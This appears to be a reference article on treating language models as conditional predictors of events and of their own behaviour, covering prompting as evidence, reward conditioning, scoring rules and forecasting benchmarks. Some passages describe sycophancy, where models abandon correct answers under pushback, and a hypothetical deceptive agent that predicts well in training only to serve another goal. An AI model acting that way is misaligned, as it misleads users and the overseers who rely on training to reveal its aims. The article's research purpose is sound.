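# Language models as conditional predictors of events and of their own behaviour

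## What does it mean to use a language model as a conditional predictor?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a news story, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and it produces a whole continuation by choosing a word and repeating the step. People use the model as a conditional predictor when they read that continuation as a forecast of what would happen given the situation the opening describes (the scenario). The forecast may be about an event, what some other person or system will do, or the model's own behaviour.

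Forecasters want probabilities for events, and AI developers want warning of how a model will behave where they cannot easily test it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet. A more ambitious use is to get difficult work out of powerful models by having them predict what capable people would produce. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* and considered it the safest known way to draw on abilities at or slightly above the human level.

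### A prompt as evidence

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, an algorithm adjusts the network to give high probability to each token in an enormous collection of documents, given the tokens before it. The network thus learns to estimate p(next token | all earlier tokens). Multiplying these probabilities along a document gives the probability of the whole document. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

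Conditioning a language model means fixing some text, data or training signal so that the output follows the probabilities the model assigns given that information. In the basic case, a prompt fixes the first tokens, and the model draws the rest from its distribution given those tokens.

Why should a few lines of text steer a model so strongly? Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave an early formal answer. Their example is a prompt for GPT-3, a model of 2020, with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", although nothing in the prompt states that the task is to name nationalities. In their account every training document has a hidden "concept" behind it, such as the usual format of a short biography, and a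 good predictor has to infer the concept in order to guess the next token. The prediction is then an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = the sum, over all concepts, of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each line of the prompt shifts weight among the concepts. Suppose two concepts start out equally probable and every example is twice as probable under the first as under the second. After ten independent examples, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first, so it dominates the average.

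Prompts that list examples don't read like ordinary documents; a biography, for instance, would not jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the most probable completion still converges on the right one as examples are added, provided that the right concept differs from the alternatives by more than the error the unusual format introduces. They assumed a model that fits its training distribution exactly, used a simplified statistical process to generate the documents, and ran their experiments on a small artificial dataset. Their result therefore explains how a prompt can work as evidence, but does not establish that large commercial models compute anything similar.

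### What post-training changes

Few people use base models directly. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a base model becomes an assistant such as Anthropic's Claude. A rudimentary assistant needs only a prompt laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". The prompt may also include sample conversations in which the Assistant is helpful (one early version used fourteen). The model is still predicting text, but it is conditioned on a prompt that makes helpful text the most probable kind. In post-training, developers change the network itself by training it on such dialogues, using examples or rewards, until the Assistant gives the kind of replies they prefer.

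It is an open question whether a language model is still a predictor after post-training. On one view it is, because each training episode is further evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and the finished model predicts what that character would write. Marks and colleagues judge this view somewhat too strong for the evidence, and one of their experiments shows why. They wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide which of two tasks the user gave, and cut it off just before the result. In one version, heads meant an innocent probability puzzle and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it favoured whichever result led to the task it tends to choose in other tests, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. The tasks have no effect on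 how a fair coin lands, so post-training had biased the model's prediction about the world.

### The camera analogy

Hubinger and colleagues explain what a language model predicts by comparing its training data to the view of a camera. The comparison comes from an earlier report by Paul Christiano and others, which describes a predictor that forecasts the images from a security camera in a vault holding a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the lens that shows the diamond still in place, the correct forecast is the same as if nothing had happened. The forecast is about the image, and about the diamond only to the extent that the image depends on it.

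For a language model, the "camera" is the procedure that turned the world into training data. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, a program collects part of it, filters discard some of that, and a last step splits the rest into tokens. To predict the tokens well, a model needs some representation of both the world and this procedure. Hubinger and colleagues picture the world as a set of hidden variables, whose probable values the model infers from the tokens it has and then uses to predict further tokens. They offer this as a way to think about prediction, and it doesn't assume anything about the network's internal structure.

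No prompt can therefore elicit something that could never have left a trace in the training data. The date of a text is also a hidden variable, so a model asked for an article from 2050 may produce what a present-day author would write under that date.

The analogy also distinguishes conditioning on a fact, such as "the diamond is in the vault", from conditioning on evidence, such as "the camera shows a diamond in the vault". Hubinger and colleagues call the second an observation conditional, and it is the only kind that language models accept. A user who heads a prompt "New York Times" has conditioned on a text that contains those words, which could also be a parody or a novel. Adding a web address helps, but the address is also an observation, and someone could have faked or mislabelled it.

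Suppose a collection of documents contains one genuine report that researchers have cured a disease, and ten stories or jokes with the same headline. Given only the headline, a perfect predictor of these documents continues with the genuine report one time in eleven. A user who wants the genuine report has to add observations to the prompt that would be likely if the cure were real but not if the headline belonged to a story or joke.

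Conditioning on a future event can also change the probability of earlier events, even though the later event doesn't cause them. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, learning that someone will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. Conditioning on a scenario therefore also makes the history that best explains it more likely, and the user may not have thought of that history. Hubinger gives an example about himself. If a model has little information about him and is told that he has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he went home to his family. He grew up in the Bay Area, so a better-informed model would give more probability to another explanation, possibly an earthquake.

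### Events, other agents, and the model itself

The most familiar case is predicting an event, such as whether a central bank will raise its interest rate at its next meeting, given a report that inflation has risen for three months. The event has only one outcome, which the forecaster learns after the meeting.

Predicting another agent means predicting what a person, an institution or another AI system will do. Marks and colleagues had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David has secretly been pursuing the same job, and in the completed story he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. It also needs to represent their surroundings, because Hubinger and colleagues argue that human behaviour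 is not well defined apart from an environment.

A language model can also predict its own behaviour. One of Blandfort and Pawar's tests concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. A model answers an exam question correctly, the user objects, and the experimenters record how often the model gives up its correct answer. They also ask the model to predict that rate. Because the same model makes the forecast and produces the outcome, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. Such access is not guaranteed. The model generates the forecast in one context and the behaviour in another, and the two can disagree. On one exam subject, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time, and it predicted the same rate for capable AI assistants in general.

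### Rival descriptions

The claim that a language model is a predictor of the world is a hypothesis about how the model works internally. Good performance in training is also consistent with other hypotheses. Hubinger and colleagues list about nine, including that the model is a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks one human author at a time from a repertoire, or one of several kinds of agent.

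They expect models to rely less on the heuristics as capabilities improve, because predicting what people will do requires some of the goal-directed search that people carry out. This argument concerns very capable models, and weaker ones may still rely heavily on rules of thumb. They also argue against the one-author simulator, on the grounds that what an author writes depends on the world around the author. Marks and colleagues defend a broader version, in which pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This is close to the predictor hypothesis but emphasises that the model is predicting characters.

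An agent would be a real alternative to a pure predictor because it selects outputs for their effects, while a pure predictor gives the best prediction at each step regardless of its effects. A model that maximised its long-run accuracy, for example, might write a less probable sentence now to make later text easier to predict. A deceptive agent would predict well during training only as a means to some other end. A user can change what a predictor predicts by changing the scenario, but an agent may pursue the same objective in every scenario.

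The evidence on current assistants is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued the sentence as if it were a line in a programming file, much as a base model would. That counts against a hidden agent with steady goals of its own. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 never continued a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a dialogue, whereas a pure document predictor would have done so at least sometimes. Together with the coin-flip results, these findings make the predictor hypothesis a reasonable first approximation for base models but only a partial one for post-trained models.

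### Scoring a prediction

A language model's predictions can be right or wrong whatever goes on inside the model, but a forecast of 0.7 is neither true nor false when the event happens. The two standard scores for probability forecasts are the Brier score and the log score, both used here as losses, so lower is better. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log loss, which Gneiting lists as the "ignorance score", is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

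| Forecast | Brier loss, event happens | Brier loss, event does not | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The Brier loss and the log loss differ in how heavily they penalise confident errors. The Brier loss for a single yes-or-no event never exceeds 1, while the log loss grows without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty in something false. A base model is trained entirely by pre-training, which minimises the average log loss over tokens.

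Both reward honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution that the outcome really comes from, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. They treat scores as rewards to maximise; *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most later work treats them as losses. For the Brier loss the proof is short. If the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected loss is

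q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. If q is 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21, and reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 raises it to 0.25. This assumes that the report does not affect the event.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, 24 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are wet. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but far more useful, and has an average Brier loss of 0.15, compared with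 0.21 for the first.

Predictions of behaviour usually concern rates, so they are scored with different measures. Blandfort and Pawar divide each test into conditions, such as the different exam subjects in the sycophancy test, and measure how often the behaviour occurs in each. Their main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. They also report the average absolute error and the signed bias, which is negative when predictions are too low on average.

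Predictions can correlate well with the measured rates and still have a large average error, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives in to pushback on 10%, 20% and 30% of questions in three subjects. Predictions of 40%, 50% and 60% correlate perfectly with the measured rates but are each 30 percentage points too high. A flat prediction of 20% has no bias and an average error of under 7 points, but it doesn't show which subject is the riskiest, and Blandfort and Pawar score such a constant answer as zero.

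Chance variation in the measured rates also limits how high the correlation can be. With only ten trials per subject, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate the highest correlation the noise allows in each case, and also report results as a share of that ceiling. A correlation of 0.4 is 80% of the ceiling if the ceiling is 0.5, but only about 42% if it is 0.95.

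## How is a model conditioned on a scenario?

### Prompts and source labels

The simplest method is to write the scenario and let the model continue it. A prompt such as "The central bank raised its rate on Thursday. On Friday, share prices" doesn't specify who is writing, when, for whom, or whether the account is true, so the model has to infer these.

Hubinger and colleagues showed how much that inference matters with GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), it wrote an article explaining that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is an alignment research group), it wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The added words made a document claiming a solution more probable, but this doesn't show that the model was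 giving its best attempt at one.

Training data also contains prompts that people have written for language models. If a scenario is very improbable, the best explanation of the text may therefore be that someone invented it to query a model. The most probable continuation is then more of the prompt rather than an account of what would happen.

Developers can reduce this ambiguity by attaching metadata, such as a web address and a date, to every training document. A user can then supply the address and date of the document they want. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting these labels at random points in the text, so that a user can also stop partway through a document and have the model predict its source and date. They also suggest using only genuine labels in training, because a model trained on false labels will treat later ones as possibly false. After training, a user could still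 attach an invented label, such as a date in 2030, provided that the model has learned to predict its training data and not whatever users type.

Most experiments with source labels have instead aimed to make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results of a standard model trained on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference to training speed. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that random strings worked as well as real addresses, as long as the same string always replaced the same address. The gain therefore seems to come from learning which documents share a source. This is little help to a forecaster who wants to condition on a source or date absent from the training data.

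Training with labels may also make a model worse at inferring a scenario from a plain prompt, which is usually a short passage. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study using artificial grammars, found that models trained with metadata were worse at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short passage.

### Fine-tuning and reward

Some scenarios are too long for a prompt, since a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. A developer can instead use supervised fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on documents from the scenario, such as ten thousand news articles written during recessions. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that this has the same mathematical form as pre-training, because both minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence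 from the data to the model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical.

Fine-tuning thus determines how often each kind of text should appear, but not which shared feature of the documents the model will treat as the condition. If all the recession articles came from one newspaper, the model may learn the newspaper's style as well as the state of the economy. Hubinger and colleagues expect little trouble as long as the new data resembles pre-training data. They worry more about fine-tuning on the model's own output, or on texts selected for a high score, because no natural process of collecting documents would have produced such a dataset.

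A user may also be able to recognise a suitable text but not write one, for example a report that three independent experts would accept. Reinforcement learning suits this case. The model produces texts, a person or program gives each text x a reward r(x), and an algorithm makes highly rewarded texts more probable. But Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone ruins the model as a predictor, because the optimal model puts all its probability on whichever text has the highest reward, however improbable that text was before training.

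The usual remedy is to penalise the model for leaving its original distribution p0. Training then maximises

(average reward under p) − β × KL(p, p0)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this is

p*(x) = p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute p* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(p, p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is at its highest, zero, when p equals p*.

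Suppose 20% of a model's continuations contain an event, and the reward is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The event's share rises to about 40% with β = 1, about 65% with β = 0.5, and over 99.9% with β = 0.1. Continuations with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the model still predicts how the event would come about.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with p0 as the prior and the reward as evidence. The match is exact if β is 1 and r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x meets the condition. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for that probability and using its logarithm as the reward. A simple yes-or-no condition requires no training, because a user can sample continuations and discard those that fail. Rare conditions require many samples, about 10,000 per usable text if one text in 10,000 meets the condition.

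A reward does not determine what the model is conditioned on. Hubinger and colleagues note that if human raters reward images of beautiful scenes, the model might come to predict a more beautiful world, the raters' particular taste, or the work of someone eager to please them. All three would earn the same reward in training.

Training may also miss the target distribution. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a yes-or-no reward, an ideal update preserves the relative probabilities of the successful outputs. Real updates rely on limited samples, and the resulting noise accumulates, so variety tends to decline over many updates. The KL penalty counteracts this loss but does not remove its cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards less variety to the goal of maximising average reward, and warns that developers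 have to tune the penalty carefully. The formula for p* therefore describes the target of this kind of training, and a finished model may not match it closely.

### The future or an imagined present

If a model is given a date in 2050 and writes as a present-day author would, it may be predicting correctly from what it has learned. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to a document being written in the present but dated 2050, as fiction or by mistake, and one in a billion to a document really being from 2050. Given only the date, the present-day document is then 1,000 times more likely. The problem is smaller for a date next month, because the model is uncertain about exactly when its training data ends.

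In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues reported informal tests of this with versions of GPT-3.5. Even when they told the model to write from a future date, it tended to use "today" for the actual present. When they asked it whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, although it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues that an article was fake, such as snow in New York in July. The researchers removed an example in which a future date had seemed to improve the model's answer, because further tests convinced them that the effect was not clearly real. They tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

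The closest later test is *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), which infers a model's "current year" from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, this year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The result is consistent with the idea that models write as if the present were the time of their latest data, but it doesn't show whether they would treat a future-dated article as genuine. Most of the models were also small by current standards.

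Training a model on documents in date order is one possible remedy. At every step the model has been trained only on earlier documents, so predicting the next one is a real forecast. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes two model families built this way, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. The developers trained the first versions on text up to 1999, then continued year by year, saving one version of each for every year up to 2024. A researcher can ask the 2005 version about 2006 with less risk that the answer was in its training data.

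The method depends on accurate dates. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that scanned print with the wrong date can leak later information into a model with an earlier cutoff. The related method in *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate sub-models on different periods and switches off any that are newer than the year in question. This reduced date-inconsistent answers by roughly 15%. However, its dates record when someone collected a document, which may be long after it was written.

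Training on documents in time order also gives a model little practice at predicting far ahead. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the next document usually comes very soon after the previous one, and that the data can contain only a few long gaps. A model might therefore become good at predicting the next hour without learning to predict the next decade.

Sorting training data by date may even make date labels less effective. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) shows that chronological and shuffled training have the same overall objective, but that the year label is much less useful in chronological training. The label helps determine which of a person's successive employers to predict when a batch mixes years, but it adds almost no information in a chronological batch, where nearly every record has the same year.

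### Asking for a probability or counting outcomes

Once the scenario is fixed, there are two main ways to get a forecast out of the model. The user can ask for a probability, or sample many continuations and count how many contain the event. If 62 of 100 do, the estimate is 0.62, with a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.05

Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 2,400 samples. Rare events are also easy to miss, because an event with a probability of 1% is absent from all 100 continuations more than a third of the time.

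The estimate also depends on what counts as the event. If 62 of 100 continuations contain it, 20 rule it out and 18 leave it unsettled, the estimate is 0.62 with the unsettled cases included and 0.76 without them. Reading the probability of a particular phrase directly from the model avoids sampling noise, but *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that a phrase can be improbable simply because there are other ways to describe the same outcome, and that writers do not always report outcomes faithfully.

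The standard error measures only how well the sample represents the model's own distribution, and that distribution can be badly distorted in post-trained models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an example with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the two probabilities were swapped, it always answered B. Yet it correctly gave 0.7 and 0.3 when asked to describe the distribution. To a forecaster, such a collapse would look like certainty, because the formula gives a standard error of zero if all 100 continuations contain the event.

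The same gap appeared with real opinions. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys as 100 different people, given a description of each. They measured how far the results were from the real survey by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.46 when they counted the simulated answers. Asking the model once for the distribution of answers in the population came closer, at 0.22.

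Base models sampled better than their post-trained versions, though still not reliably. In three model families, the average distance from simple target distributions was about 0.2 for base models and 0.34 to 0.54 after post-training. In OLMo-2, an openly documented model, the distance grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44.

Better prompts do not solve the problem. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small post-trained model to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68%. The best method they tried without further training reduced the general sampling error by only 19%. Further training, which rewarded the model for outcomes it had been producing too rarely, lowered the probability of heads to 4%, still eight times too high.

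*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when asked to state a distribution of human behaviour than when researchers sampled from them, but models trained specifically on behavioural data tended to be more accurate when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution.

Asking is therefore the safer default for a post-trained assistant, while sampling makes more sense for a base model or one trained to reproduce a distribution. These tests mostly used short answers with a known correct distribution. A forecast of a single future event has no such distribution to check against, and a long continuation can vary in more ways.

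### Observing and intervening

An accurate forecast may still be the answer to a different question from the one the user had in mind. Suppose half of all firms are risky and half are safe, and inspectors audit 80% of the risky firms and 20% of the safe ones. Without an audit, 40% of risky firms and 10% of safe firms have an incident, and an audit halves both rates.

| | Share of all firms | Incident rate |
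|---|---|---|
| Risky, audited | 40% | 20% |
| Risky, not audited | 10% | 40% |
| Safe, audited | 10% | 5% |
| Safe, not audited | 40% | 10% |

Among audited firms, incidents occur in (0.40 × 20% + 0.10 × 5%) / 0.50 = 17%. Among unaudited firms, the figure is (0.10 × 40% + 0.40 × 10%) / 0.50 = 16%. Audits appear useless or even slightly harmful because inspectors mostly visit firms that were already risky. But auditing every firm would halve the incident rate, from 25% with no audits to 12.5%.

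The 17% is the observational probability P(incident | audit), which is how often incidents occur in firms that happen to have had an audit. The 12.5% is the interventional probability P(incident | do(audit)), where "do" means that someone imposes the audit regardless of the type of firm.

Given the prompt "The firm was audited in March. Over the following year, it", a model that has learned these frequencies is likely to return something close to 17%, because a good predictor of text uses the audit as evidence that the firm was risky. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that such a prompt is ambiguous and that models will plausibly interpret it observationally, because most of their training data is observational.

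Gui and Toubia (revised 2025) tested this with shopping decisions. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, the prices of 40 grocery products, varying each from zero to twice the normal price. When they raised a product's price, the model also filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product. Simulated demand first rose with price and then fell, while demand among 991 human participants fell steadily as price rose, as demand usually does.

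Putting the hidden variable into the prompt can correct for this. In the audit example, a model told that a firm is risky should predict 20% with an audit and 40% without, which shows the true effect. But the user has to know which variable to include, and a model may be a poor guide. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked models of the time which variables could distort the results of a well-known heart-drug study. The models labelled a variable as distorting only slightly more often when experts had done so than when they had not, even though the models' training data included text about the experts' choices.

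Adding details can also change the behaviour the model predicts. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never bought it if it cost more. Real shoppers pay less attention to such comparisons. In another test, adding personal characteristics reduced the error at first, but adding more increased it.

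Gui and Toubia had more success with a prompt that explained how the price was set. It stated that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer did not know this. The revised prompt reduced the average error by between 1% and over 60% across several generations of GPT models. For GPT-4o-mini, the error in the predicted purchase probability fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large. Fine-tuning on human answers about other types of product reduced it to 0.13, and adding the revised prompt reduced it to 0.11.

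For the audit question, the corresponding prompt would specify that inspectors chose firms by lottery, or that a new rule required an audit of every firm. An accurate predictor should then return about 12.5%. The lottery is the better condition because a new rule also gives the model evidence about risk. Governments often introduce such rules after a series of incidents, so the model may infer that the whole industry is riskier than usual.

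This correction assumes that the model's underlying frequencies are right. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) proves that if a model's observational distribution is wrong, its answers about interventions are not guaranteed to be valid, even if its causal picture is correct.

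## How well do language models predict events and experimental results?

The cleanest way to test whether a model has the right underlying frequencies is to collect its forecasts of events that nobody can know yet, then score them once the outcomes are known. This takes months, so many researchers use backtesting instead. They restrict a model to the information available at some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. Several early claims that language models forecast as well as people came from backtests.

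### Why past events are a weak test

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways answers leak into a backtest. Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. For example, someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not have been settled by then. At least 3.8% of the questions in one 2024 dataset had a flaw of this kind, as did at least 10% in another dataset.

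Web searches are another source of leaks. Most forecasting systems look up news, and in a backtest the researchers tell the search engine to return only pages from before a cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo with a cutoff of September 2024, and got a page dated January 2024 that highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October 2024. Search results can leak information even when their dates are correct. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed results about the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the search engine ranks old pages by what became important later.

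Developers also publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model, but it is only a rough guide. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Telling a model to ignore what it knows also does not help much. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know an outcome.

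Hindsight also affects which questions people write. Some researchers generate questions from old news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One dataset made this way includes the question of whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly through such shortcuts. They argue that published scores are hard to trust, but do not claim to have proved that leaks inflated any of them.

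*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system "indistinguishable" from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting competitions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system had a Brier loss of 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it live against market prices, but the 64 questions were too few to determine which was more accurate.

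### Live forecasting tests

The past questions in that comparison came from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). It is normally a live test that accepts forecasts only on questions that are still open. Its "dataset" questions apply templates to statistics such as share prices and conflict deaths, while its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The mix is not representative of what people want to know. One database of armed conflicts supplied just over half of the 6,402 questions in a breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce.

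*ForecastBench* (2024) reported that the best language models trailed superforecasters. They still did in October 2025, when GPT-4.5 had a Brier loss of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was only slightly behind overall. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish parity, particularly for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems.

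The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. FRI last collected superforecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to cover the period since then, which it says becomes less reliable over time. It plans a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts and so has a financial interest in the comparison, makes the age of the human forecasts its main objection in *Not So Fast*.

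Market questions raise a further difficulty because forecasters receive the current market price and can copy it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with that price as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. FRI had emphasised that Cassi's system now ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, but neither has been shown to add information beyond the price.

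Metaculus prevents this kind of copying by hiding its human experts' forecasts from the bots. In its tournament from January to April 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten "Pros", forecasters with top records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus then combined the best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the Pros. In the table, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

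| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In 2026, the Pro team was still more accurate on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten individual Pros outscored every bot.

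On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. People and bots answer the same questions, which in the summer included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A year earlier, a Metaculus bot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro had come 37th out of 551. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

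The Cup is a less rigorous comparison than the match against the Pros, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and its questions cover only about four months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen likens such placings to "exhibition results".

Rankings also favour gamblers. Suppose that every question in a contest depends on one election, which could go either way. A forecaster who answers 50% throughout has a Brier loss of 0.25. Another guesses the winner and answers every question 95% or 5% to match. Their loss is 0.0025 if the guess is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The average is about 0.45, much worse than 0.25, but if many entrants gamble like this, one who guessed right will rank first. Large winnings on prediction markets need the same caution, because people hear about the winners. One of Preseen's developers,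 for example, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

On this evidence, the best AI systems are about as accurate as strong human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. These systems do more than prompt a model with a question. Metaculus gives its own simple bots the question, its exact criteria, a summary of recent news and the date. It prompts them to consider how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed, describe one scenario for "yes" and one for "no", and then give a probability. None of these bots reached the top ten in 2026. The winning bot ran several research processes in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Search matters most. Removing it from the AIA system in a live test made the Brier loss 3.6 times as large.

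Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving, that year, one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. These misses may amount to one large error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together.

### Predicting the results of experiments

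An experiment is an unusually clear scenario for a predictor, because researchers usually assign treatments at random and the question is plainly about an intervention.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test in social science. It covers 70 American survey experiments, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. For each experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, profiles of imaginary participants and the material that real participants had seen, and it answered as each person. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers for each treatment. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, which covered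 476 effects.

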